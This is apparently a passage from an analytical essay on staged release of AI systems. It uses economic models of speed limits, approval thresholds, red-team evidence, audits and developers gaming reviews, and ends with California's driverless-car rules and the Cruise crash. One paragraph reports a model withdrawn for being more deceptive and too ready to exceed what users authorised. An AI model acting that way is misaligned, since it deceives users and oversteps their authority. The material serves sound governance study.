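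A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose each million users of an AI system brings society $10 million a year if the system is safe and costs society $40 million a year if it is harmful. Everyone thinks it is 85 per cent likely to be safe. The system can be released to nobody, 1 million people or 10 million people in the first year, and to up to 10 million in the second. The table shows the best choice if everyone learns at the end of the first year whether the system is safe.

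| How people learn the truth | Can the release be undone? | Best first-year release | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research | No | Nobody | $85 million |
| Use by at least 1 million people | No | 1 million people | $81.5 million |
| Either way | Yes | 10 million people | $110 million |

The reviewer has no reason to delay a release that can be undone, because the system is worth having on average and the reviewer can withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful. But if a large release can't be undone, society would be stuck with the system even if it turned out to be harmful.

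Now suppose the system is only 75 per cent likely to be safe, so that it does more harm than good on average. If outside research will settle whether it is safe, it is best to wait, even if the release is reversible. If only use can settle it, it is best to release the system to 1 million people at an expected loss of $2.5 million, because otherwise nobody will find out whether it is worth having.

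The case for delay is therefore strongest when a release can't be reversed and outsiders can study the system's risks in the meantime. Publishing a model's weights is an example, if researchers already have access to the model. The case for speed is stronger for a hosted service that the developer can switch off, as long as the harm done before then is small.

### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. The developer chooses the technology's level at each date, ℓ = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T), and the level can never fall. Both sides learn as the level rises and as time passes, but the developer may learn more. The developer also puts more weight on the benefits than on the harms. If society's payoff is v, the developer's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex with g(0) = 0. A developer that receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth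 of the harms fits this description.

An adaptive speed limit is a path of caps ℓ̄ = (ℓ̄₁, …, ℓ̄_T) that never falls, with each cap depending only on what the reviewer knows by then. The developer pays

φ_t = 0 if ℓ_t ≤ ℓ̄_t, and +∞ otherwise.

The reviewer sets the caps by asking what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It chooses the path that maximises

E[Σ β^(t−1) · V(μ_t, ℓ_t)],

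where V is society's expected payoff, μ_t is the current belief that the technology is good, and β here is the discount factor. For the irreversible system in the table, the cap would be zero or 1 million people in the first year, depending on how people learn. It would rise to 10 million in the second year if the news was good and stay where it was if the news was bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 states that this speed limit solves

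max over φ of [min over F and U of E[Σ β^(t−1) · V(μ_t, ℓ*_t)]],

where F is what the developer learns, U is its preferences and ℓ* is the path it chooses under the rule φ. In other words, no other rule gives society a better worst case when the reviewer is unsure what the developer knows and how much it cares about harm.

The proof has two parts. The developer might know nothing that the reviewer doesn't, so no rule can guarantee society more than the reviewer could achieve by running the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the speed limit guarantees at least that much. A developer that always goes right up to the limit does exactly what the reviewer would have done. One that goes more slowly does so because it expects to gain by holding back, and in that case

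society's gain from holding back ≥ (developer's gain from holding back) / g′(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. So when the developer gains from going slower, society does too.

Suppose holding back would avoid $100 million of harm if the technology is bad and give up $5 million of benefit if it is good. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm will hold back only if it thinks the technology is more than about 33 per cent likely to be bad. Holding back is better for society whenever that likelihood is above about 5 per cent.

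This argument depends on the developer having no other reason to go slowly. Companies also hold back because they are short of computing capacity, as OpenAI did with the fast version of GPT-5.6. Holding back for that reason doesn't mean they have learned anything bad, and society may simply lose the benefits of faster deployment.

A reviewer may later want to change its own rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining dates would do at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. Theorem 2 states that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit φ* is the only time-consistent rule that achieves the guarantee in Theorem 1.

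The reviewer would keep to the speed limit because each cap is what it would choose anyway with its current information. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same caps and must let the developer reach them without paying anything overall. Such a rule could still charge a developer partway to a cap and refund the money only if it continues to the cap. But the reviewer would later want to remove the refund, because without it some developers would stop earlier and society would be better off.

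A reviewer can therefore announce this year's cap without making promises about next year's. However, the theorem assumes that the reviewer wants what is best for society, and real reviewers face political pressure, which a later section covers. A time-consistent reviewer also never withholds a stage as punishment if it believes the stage is worth granting, so it gives up a threat that would encourage hidden effort.

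### Safety effort that changes the risk

In the main versions of these models, the harm is set from the start, so a developer can learn about the risk, go slowly or stop, but it can't reduce the harm by, for example, spending two months repairing a filter. We can therefore learn little from them about whether staging makes developers more careful.

*Technology Speed Limits* has a brief extension on reducing the risk, in which a bad technology can become good at a rate λ(l, t) that depends on the level and the date and may be lower at higher levels. Going slowly then gives people time to pass laws, develop vaccines or do safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo state that a speed limit is still the best rule, as long as the reviewer accounts for this possible improvement when setting the caps.

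The extension models preparation as well as learning, but not hidden effort. The rate of improvement depends only on the level and the date, so a developer that spends $20 million on repairs makes its technology safe no sooner than one that spends nothing. A model of moral hazard would also need the rate to depend on the developer's unseen work.

A speed limit could still reward that work as a side effect. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of being safe by the next decision if the developer spends $20 million on repairs, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the reviewer can tell whether the model is safe and raises the cap only if it is, the repairs raise the chance of reaching the next stage by 30 percentage points. With the same $200 million stage as in the first worked example, the repairs are again worth $57 million to the developer, so it makes them. If the reviewer recognises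 a safe model only a third of the time and otherwise keeps the cap where it is, the repairs are worth only $19 million, so the developer doesn't make them. The reviewer doesn't need to commit to anything in advance, because it only acts on the information it has. But it also can't strengthen an incentive that is too weak.

The reviewer's job is also harder in practice than in these models. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the result of the trial, but the developer often runs the trial and keeps the logs. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the reviewer can see the level of the technology and enforce the limit. They leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it.

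They also assume that the reviewer interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose a harmful system has a 10 per cent chance of showing a problem in any quarter, but the reviewer thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If the reviewer starts out 85 per cent sure that the system is safe, then after three quarters without a problem it will be 99 per cent sure, when the evidence justifies only 89 per cent. A cap that rises with the reviewer's confidence would then rise too fast, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

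## What evidence should open the next stage

Before granting the next stage, a reviewer can ask for test results, a clean record from the last stage, a written argument or an inspector's report on how the company works. The choice affects how safe the released systems are and whether the developer gains by taking care. If tests show that a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the reviewer has a good reason to allow its release. But a careless developer's weak model would pass those tests as easily as a careful developer's, so the tests give developers no incentive to take care.

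The main proposals differ in what the developer must show, who judges it and what happens if the evidence falls short.

| Proposal | What the developer must show | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | The model lacks a named dangerous ability, or the safeguards for it are ready | Usually the developer | The developer delays release or further training |
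| Safety case | A structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Company leaders or a regulator | That use does not go ahead |
| Release gate | Good results on independent tests | A regulator | More tests, stronger safeguards or more training |
| Approval modelled on medicines | Results from a required series of experiments | A regulator | No licence, so no release |

### If-then commitments

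A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, describes commitments in which a developer whose model has capability X will delay deployment or development until it has safeguards Y in place. The primer's main example is a model that can guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

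The ideal test for the dangerous ability would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use approximations, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, much more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the questions probably could not manage the real task, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

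A model may do better than it did in testing if it is given different prompts, extra tools or further training, so testers have to try hard to get its best performance. A developer's commitment can leave a buffer by requiring safeguards as soon as tests suggest that the model is close to a dangerous ability. A red team, meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, checks the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the model. It approves the safeguards only if it can't get that help.

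These commitments give a developer a reason to work on safeguards early, because otherwise a finished model may have to wait for them. They also give the developer a reason not to look very hard for the dangerous ability, a problem the next section discusses.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 companies had published such policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. The survey records whether a policy contains such a condition, so its counts are little guide to how firm the conditions are. xAI is among the nine, for example, but its policy says only that the company "may" temporarily shut a system down.

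### How assessors graded the company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies on 65 criteria. The assessors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low marks were to be expected. The marks ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

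The most important criteria for staged release concern proof that safeguards are sufficient. No company scored above 25 per cent for showing that its protections against misuse met its own thresholds. On protections against theft of the model, Amazon scored 50 per cent because it verifies some of them mathematically, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 described a process for outsiders to verify the protections against misuse, and both can choose whether to use it.

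No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Without one, a company and its critics can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards passed. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing, so a careless competitor could lower the standard for everyone.

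Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, but a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third in the grading. Anthropic has since replaced the version they graded, and the new one has a weaker pledge to pause.

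These documents have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and companies can use their frameworks to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit both sets of rules. A $1 million fine would not change the developer's decision in the earlier worked example, where safety effort cost $20 million. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, which are hard to violate.

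### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and nuclear power plant operators must produce one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for advanced AI, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

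A developer usually has three possible arguments: the model is unable to do the harm, the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Suppose a company wants to offer a model that is good at finding software flaws to 1,000 vetted security firms. It cannot argue that the model is unable to do harm. It might instead argue that the vetting keeps criminals out, that monitoring catches stolen accounts within an hour, and that an hour is too short to do serious damage. The reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each claim and look for anything the argument leaves out.

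This suits staged deployment because a change of stage changes the context. When the company wants to open the model to the public, the claim about vetting no longer holds, and the company has to replace it. A list of tests the model passed last month would not reveal the gap.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training in September 2026. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior leaders would review the documents, and each could veto the run. The executives in charge would answer for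 the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training and limits on how often a model recognises it is being tested. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

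Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider scheme with three stages: research in sealed environments, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Voluntary guidance from three American agencies also leaves the decision to the developer. It asks companies to work with outside auditors but to start or resume a run only if their own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

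Internal reviewers sometimes block a release. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to exceed what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the decision but reports that OpenAI's chief executive described it as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

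### Regulators as gatekeepers

A regulator could make the decision instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches how this might develop from existing duties. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, later submit a case that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval to begin. After training, a regulator would decide whether to allow release based on tests by independent bodies. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training.

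For the developer, that outcome is mostly a delay, which was too weak a punishment in the worked example. But the proposal also includes a heavier sanction. A company that refused oversight could lose the right to assemble the large numbers of advanced chips it needs for its next model, which would put its whole future business at risk.

Medicines offer a more demanding precedent, because a drug company cannot sell a drug until the regulator accepts the results of its trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator sets a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend on them. They doubt that a simple copy would work for advanced AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and customers keep altering a model after release, so it is hard to say exactly what the regulator has approved. Many possible harms are too poorly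 understood to design a trial around. Harm can also spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce some of these problems.

A drug trial can measure a side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred. The AI harms that most worry regulators are probably far rarer, which makes the results of an AI trial much harder to interpret.

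### How little a clean first stage proves

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance r of causing a severe incident, independently of every other use. The chance of no incident in n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

r ≈ 3/n,

so after n uses without an incident, 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95 per cent of the time.

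After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a next stage of 100 million sessions would bring about 3,000 incidents. The true rate may be zero, but the clean record does not rule out 3,000 incidents. In general, a next stage k times as large as the clean one could still bring 3k incidents. To lower the bound for 100 million sessions to one incident, the reviewer would first need 300 million clean sessions.

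Even this is optimistic, because real uses are neither independent nor alike. If 100,000 sessions come from 500 customers, and the danger depends mainly on who the customer is, the relevant sample size is closer to 500. GPT-5.6 had about 20 partners in its preview. If none of them misused it, that would still be compatible with a misuse rate of up to 14 per cent among similar customers. The partners also differed from later users, because officials had approved each one. And once somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, thousands of people may try it in the same week.

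The reviewer may also miss incidents. If it notices only one in ten, the bound becomes 30/n, and the next stage could bring 30,000 incidents.

Early evidence can mislead in training too. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller runs can reveal faults cheaply. But a larger run may produce abilities that the smaller ones did not, and good results from the smaller runs would then be weak evidence about the behaviour that matters most.

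The case for opening the next stage must therefore rest mostly on other evidence. Deliberate attacks are far more informative than ordinary use, which contains very few dangerous attempts. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt to get dangerous help. The first 100,000 sessions then contain about ten attempts, and the next 100 million contain about 10,000. If testers make 3,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1 per cent. That allows about ten incidents in the next stage, compared with 3,000 under the bound from ordinary use. This holds only if the testers are as skilled as real attackers and the share of dangerous attempts does not rise when the public gets access.

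The developer can also argue that a successful attack would do limited damage, for example because its monitoring system detects misuse quickly and it can switch off the hosted service. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI staff should pause an affected training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A rule like that limits harm from risks nobody thought to test for, provided the monitoring detects them.

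### When to approve and when to withdraw

A reviewer must decide how sure to be before granting a stage and how worried to be before taking it back. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models both decisions together. An activity is either good or bad, and nobody can change which. Before introducing it, the decision-maker can run costly experiments, continuing until the evidence is strong enough to introduce the activity or poor enough to give up. After introduction, more evidence arrives from use, perhaps at a different speed, and the decision-maker withdraws the activity if enough bad news accumulates. The model therefore has three thresholds of confidence, for giving up, approving and withdrawing.

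A simplified example with invented figures shows where they come from. A system will be useful for 12 months. It brings society $10 million a month if it is safe and costs society $40 million a month if it is harmful, and one month of use will reveal which. Alternatively, the reviewer can hold the system back for a month and run a test that costs $5 million and also gives a certain answer. Let p be the reviewer's confidence that the system is safe. Releasing it now is worth

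120p − 40(1 − p),

in millions of dollars, because the reviewer would withdraw a harmful system after one month. Testing first is worth 110p − 5. Immediate release is better when p is above 70 per cent, and testing is better than giving up when p is above about 5 per cent.

Suppose the reviewer has released the system, and a worrying report arrives the next day. If withdrawal is final, the reviewer should keep the system in use as long as 120p − 40(1 − p) is positive, or until the reviewer's confidence that the system is safe falls below 25 per cent. A system that the reviewer now thinks is only 40 per cent likely to be safe should therefore stay in use, although the reviewer would never have approved it at that level. Before release the reviewer could wait and test, but withdrawal would end the chance of finding out that the system is safe.

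More severe harm raises both thresholds. If a harmful system did $400 million of damage before the reviewer could withdraw it, the reviewer would need about 96 per cent confidence to approve the system without further testing, and should withdraw it if confidence fell below 77 per cent.

Like the speed limit, these thresholds are designed for learning, and a reviewer who follows them may weaken the incentive to take care after release. In the first example, a developer that cuts its monitoring budget knows it will keep its permission until the reviewer is three-quarters sure that something is wrong. A reviewer who wants to use revocation as a threat may have to withdraw systems earlier, including some that are safe.

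### Evidence about the system and evidence about effort

Staged deployment gives a developer an incentive to do safety work only if that work raises its chance of passing to the next stage. To create that incentive, the decision to open the next stage must rely on evidence that would probably look different if the developer had skipped the work.

An accident-free first stage is weak evidence for opening the next one. If the reviewer grants the next stage whenever there has been no accident, the earlier accident rates of 0.5 per cent for a careful developer and 2 per cent for a careless one mean that care raises the chance of approval by only 1.5 percentage points. In the worked example, care would then be worth about $2.9 million to the developer, far below its cost. The next stage would have to be worth $1.4 billion for care to be worth its cost under this review.

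A red team's findings are evidence about the system, but they can support the incentive much better because they also depend on the developer's work on safeguards. If a careful developer's system withstands the attacks with probability 0.9 and a careless developer's with probability 0.5, care is worth $76 million. A safety case built on safeguards can therefore support the incentive far more than one built on the model's inability to cause harm, which gives almost no support.

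Direct evidence of effort comes from the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it planned, cut the schedule from eight weeks to two, or overruled the safety team. This evidence supports the incentive argument most directly, but it is not enough to open the next stage, because a careful developer can still build a dangerous model. A reviewer who wants both safety and effort therefore also needs evidence about the model itself. If the developer was careless, the reviewer may have to refuse a system that looks safe, which is hard to do.

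*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, which would extend outside scrutiny from the finished model to the company. Companies have promised something similar. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay prompted by the cybersecurity risks of recent models. Its first proposal was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

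An evaluator who works inside the company for months could notice a shortened test or a missing result that a visitor with access only to the finished model would miss. But evaluators who report only to the company's managers do not help an outside reviewer tell a careful developer from a careless one. They also depend on the company for access, and may start to share its outlook. All 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on committing not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. The new pledges will strengthen the incentive much more if the evaluators can report bad findings directly to whoever decides on the next stage.

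### Rewarding evidence as it accumulates

Reviews do not always happen on schedule. A regulator may step in early, or a developer may retire a model after four months because its successor is ready. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a commercial version of this problem, in which a client pays for a good AI model but the provider can secretly use a cheaper one. The client sees only whether each task succeeds, and can leave at any time.

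Simple payment rules don't give the provider a reason to use the better model. If the client pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. In one paper's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 completed 61 per cent of a set of programming tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run, so the provider could reach the first success much more cheaply with Sonnet. If the client instead pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it again has no reason to use the better model.

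The solution is to keep a running score of the evidence. After each result s, the client multiplies the score M by

(chance of s with the cheap model) / (chance of s with the good model),

starting from one. Whenever the contract ends, the client pays a fixed amount B if M is at most one, and otherwise pays nothing. With the success rates above, each success multiplies M by 0.82 and each failure by 1.28. After ten tasks, six successes earn the payment and five do not.

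Velasevic and colleagues prove that this rule needs the smallest maximum payment of any that works whenever the client leaves. That payment is

B = max over exit rules of (cost saved by cheating / difference in the chance of being paid),

which is the incentive constraint again, for the exit rule that makes cheating most attractive. If the client leaves after one task, the chances of payment differ by 11 percentage points, so B must be about nine times what the provider saves on that task.

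Under this rule, an honest provider with the good model would still go unpaid about a third of the time after ten tasks. The client can be more lenient and refuse payment only if M exceeds 20. An honest provider then loses its payment at most 5 per cent of the time, no matter when the contract ends, but the client has to offer a larger payment to keep the incentive.

That 5 per cent limit would be useful in staged deployment because the reviewer checks the evidence repeatedly. If each of ten independent reviews had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a careful developer, the developer would have a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. A running score avoids this problem. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards block 99 per cent of test attacks and a careless developer's block 95 per cent. Each blocked attack multiplies the score by 0.96, and each successful attack multiplies it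 by five. Two successful attacks at the start would take the score to 25 and stop the deployment. After 73 blocked attacks in a row, the evidence would favour the developer being careful by 20 to one.

The reviewer may not know how a careless developer's safeguards would perform. Velasevic and colleagues offer a version that needs only a promised standard, such as blocking 99 per cent of attacks. The auditor multiplies the score after each attack by

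1 + λ(0.99 − s),

where s is one if the safeguards held and zero if they did not, and λ is a stake that the auditor chooses before the attack. With λ at four, the two multipliers are again about 0.96 and five. A developer that keeps its promise has the same protection against wrongful refusal.

The theory covers only one specified way of cheating. In the experiments, a contract written to deter the use of one cheaper Claude model also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard, but the simulations included alternatives that the contract did not deter. A developer could also build up a good record and then relax. After blocking 73 attacks, it could let three through in a row and still keep its score below 20. The reviewer could prevent this by restarting the score at each stage, but then the 5 per cent limit would apply to each stage separately.

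### Cheap checks before costly ones

Inspecting effort properly is expensive, so a reviewer may not want to do it every time. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a client who first runs a cheap, unreliable check and then decides whether to pay for a better one. For example, the client might run a few tests on a piece of software and then order the full set or not, depending on the first results.

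For the developer in the worked example, the first check could be an automated attack test and the second a $5 million audit of its safety work. Suppose a careful developer passes the test 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 30 per cent. The reviewer audits only developers that fail the test, and the audit clears 95 per cent of the careful ones and 10 per cent of the careless ones. A careful developer then reaches the next stage with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and a careless one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. This makes care worth about $118 million to the developer, and if developers respond by taking care, the reviewer audits only one developer in five.

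The reviewer could also audit developers at random. In theory, a client can cut its inspection costs to almost nothing by inspecting rarely and promising an enormous payment for a good result. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and examine contracts in which an inspection can only reduce what the provider receives. Staged deployment already works that way, since the most a developer can lose in an audit is the next stage. With a stage worth $200 million and the same audit, the reviewer would have to inspect at least one developer in eight, and keep doing so even after years of finding nothing wrong.

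## How a developer can pass a review without being safe

A developer that wants to reach the next stage has an incentive to do whatever makes it more likely to pass the review. Safety work helps, but so can practising for the test or keeping quiet about an accident. If these are easier than real safety work, the developer has an incentive to do them instead.

### Effort follows the test

Suppose a developer's safety team has 20 weeks before a review. It can block known attacks, which the reviewer will try, or search for dangers nobody has thought to test for. The reviewer cannot measure that search. If the team did not have to pass the review, it would spend ten weeks on each. The work on known attacks would reduce expected harm by $60 million, and the search would reduce it by $100 million. Another ten weeks on known attacks would reduce it by only $10 million more, because the team blocks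 the worst ones first.

Now the reviewer makes the $200 million stage from the earlier examples depend on the known attacks. If each extra week spent on them raises the chance of passing by 2 percentage points, it is worth $3.8 million to the developer, while a week of searching is worth nothing. So the developer puts the whole team on known attacks. Its score improves, but the harm it prevents falls from $160 million to $70 million.

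Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the general argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which opens with the example of a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics fear that teachers will stop teaching creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the exam. In 1989, one South Carolina teacher even gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

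If the principal can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task's own cost rises. σ² is the noise in the measurement, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. If the measurement is perfect, B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6, C₂₂ is 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 4 − 3 = 1. If the tasks did not compete for the agent's time, the best reward would be 4.

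When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. For example, a tool that automates known attacks may also uncover new ones, so a reviewer can safely reward a developer for building it.

In an extreme case, the best contract has no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a customer who can measure a builder's punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and time spent on one leaves less for the other, a fixed fee is best. But this assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. A reviewer who dropped the test would be relying on the developer's own motives for safety, which were already too weak.

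Another of their results, more useful here, is that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest. An AI company could similarly give the search for unknown dangers to a separate team with its own budget, and the reviewer could check that the company had not moved the money. This would protect the team's time but would not ensure the quality of its work.

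### Dressing up the results

An entrepreneur who needs another round of funding may also make poor results look good. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003), the investor can abandon the project between rounds, which gives the entrepreneur a reason to inflate short-term performance. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), the entrepreneur always inflates it under an ordinary mix of debt and equity.

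They propose convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose a $10 million loan converts into half of a company that ends up worth $40 million. The founder keeps $30 million if the investor remains a lender but only $20 million if the investor converts. Better short-term results make the investor more likely to continue funding the company, but also more likely to convert, so inflating those results can now hurt the founder. An AI reviewer has no loan to convert, but it could discourage inflated claims by tying penalties to them. A developer that claimed its safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attacks could face a larger penalty than one that claimed less if the safeguards later stopped far fewer.

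Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, argues that convertibles fail when the founder's effort also matters, because giving up half the company after good results makes her less willing to work for them. He suggests paying founders to leave. In his main model, investors replace a founder after bad results, and the chance that an unsuitable founder manages to show good ones is

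m = (1 − a)(B + Y_l − Y_r) / k.

Here a is the chance that she is suitable, B is what staying in charge is worth to her, and Y_l is her pay if she stays and the company does badly. Y_r is the exit package, and k sets the cost of manipulation. If a is 0.6, B is $5 million, Y_l is zero and k is $4 million, then m is 50 per cent without an exit package. A $3 million package lowers it to 20 per cent, and a $5 million package removes her reason to manipulate.

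Founders with little money of their own often can't offer such packages, because too little would be left for investors, so they have to accept contracts that lead them to manipulate. Laux applies the same reasoning to staged funding and finds the distortion worst in ventures where staging would be most valuable. He also expects more manipulation in fields such as AI, where outsiders struggle to interpret performance figures.

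For a developer, the equivalent of an exit package would be a quick second review after an honest failure. This would make faking less attractive, but it would also remove most of the incentive to be careful, as the first worked example showed.

Faking adds another condition to the incentive constraint: care must pay better than faking as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose a careless developer in that example can raise its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.85 by spending $2 million on making its results look better. Real care would raise it to 0.9 but cost $20 million. Care then brings in only

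(0.9 − 0.85) × 0.95 × $200 million = $9.5 million

more than faking, and costs $18 million more. The developer fakes. The next stage would have to be worth about $380 million before care paid better.

Adding stages does not necessarily increase the total amount of faking. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares two rounds of short-term funding with one long-term round, and finds that total manipulation can be higher or lower with two rounds. In its model, anti-fraud measures work better when they target the first round, which suggests that someone reviewing an AI system should check early results especially carefully.

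### California's permits for driverless cars

California has regulated driverless cars in stages since September 2014, when its rules for testing with a driver behind the wheel took effect. Permits for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, when 50 manufacturers already had permits for the first stage, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed a thorough revision on 25 April 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load* (2025). The DMV adopted the new rules a year later, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them.

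The table shows the stages for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage.

| Stage | What the company needs first |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A permit, and proof that it can pay damages |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Commercial deployment | Another 50,000 miles without one, a safety case and a recent safety record |
| Certain later changes to the service | 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case |

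The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV can bring in outside experts to assess it. According to the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety record includes collisions, hard braking and cases in which a car got stuck during the previous year.

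The mileage proves little by itself. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a serious crash are compatible with a rate of about one every 17,000 miles. The count of hard braking is subject to the multitask problem, because a company could improve it by making its cars brake more gently, even when they ought to stop at once. The rules do prevent companies from collecting all their miles on empty suburban roads, because companies must test throughout the conditions in which they intend to operate.

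The final decision is a matter of judgement. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which, as Covington notes, the rules do not define. Such a standard is harder to game than a fixed score, but it also makes it harder for a company to predict which safety work will count.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had reached commercial deployment under the earlier rules. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately licenses paid passenger services, allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

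On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

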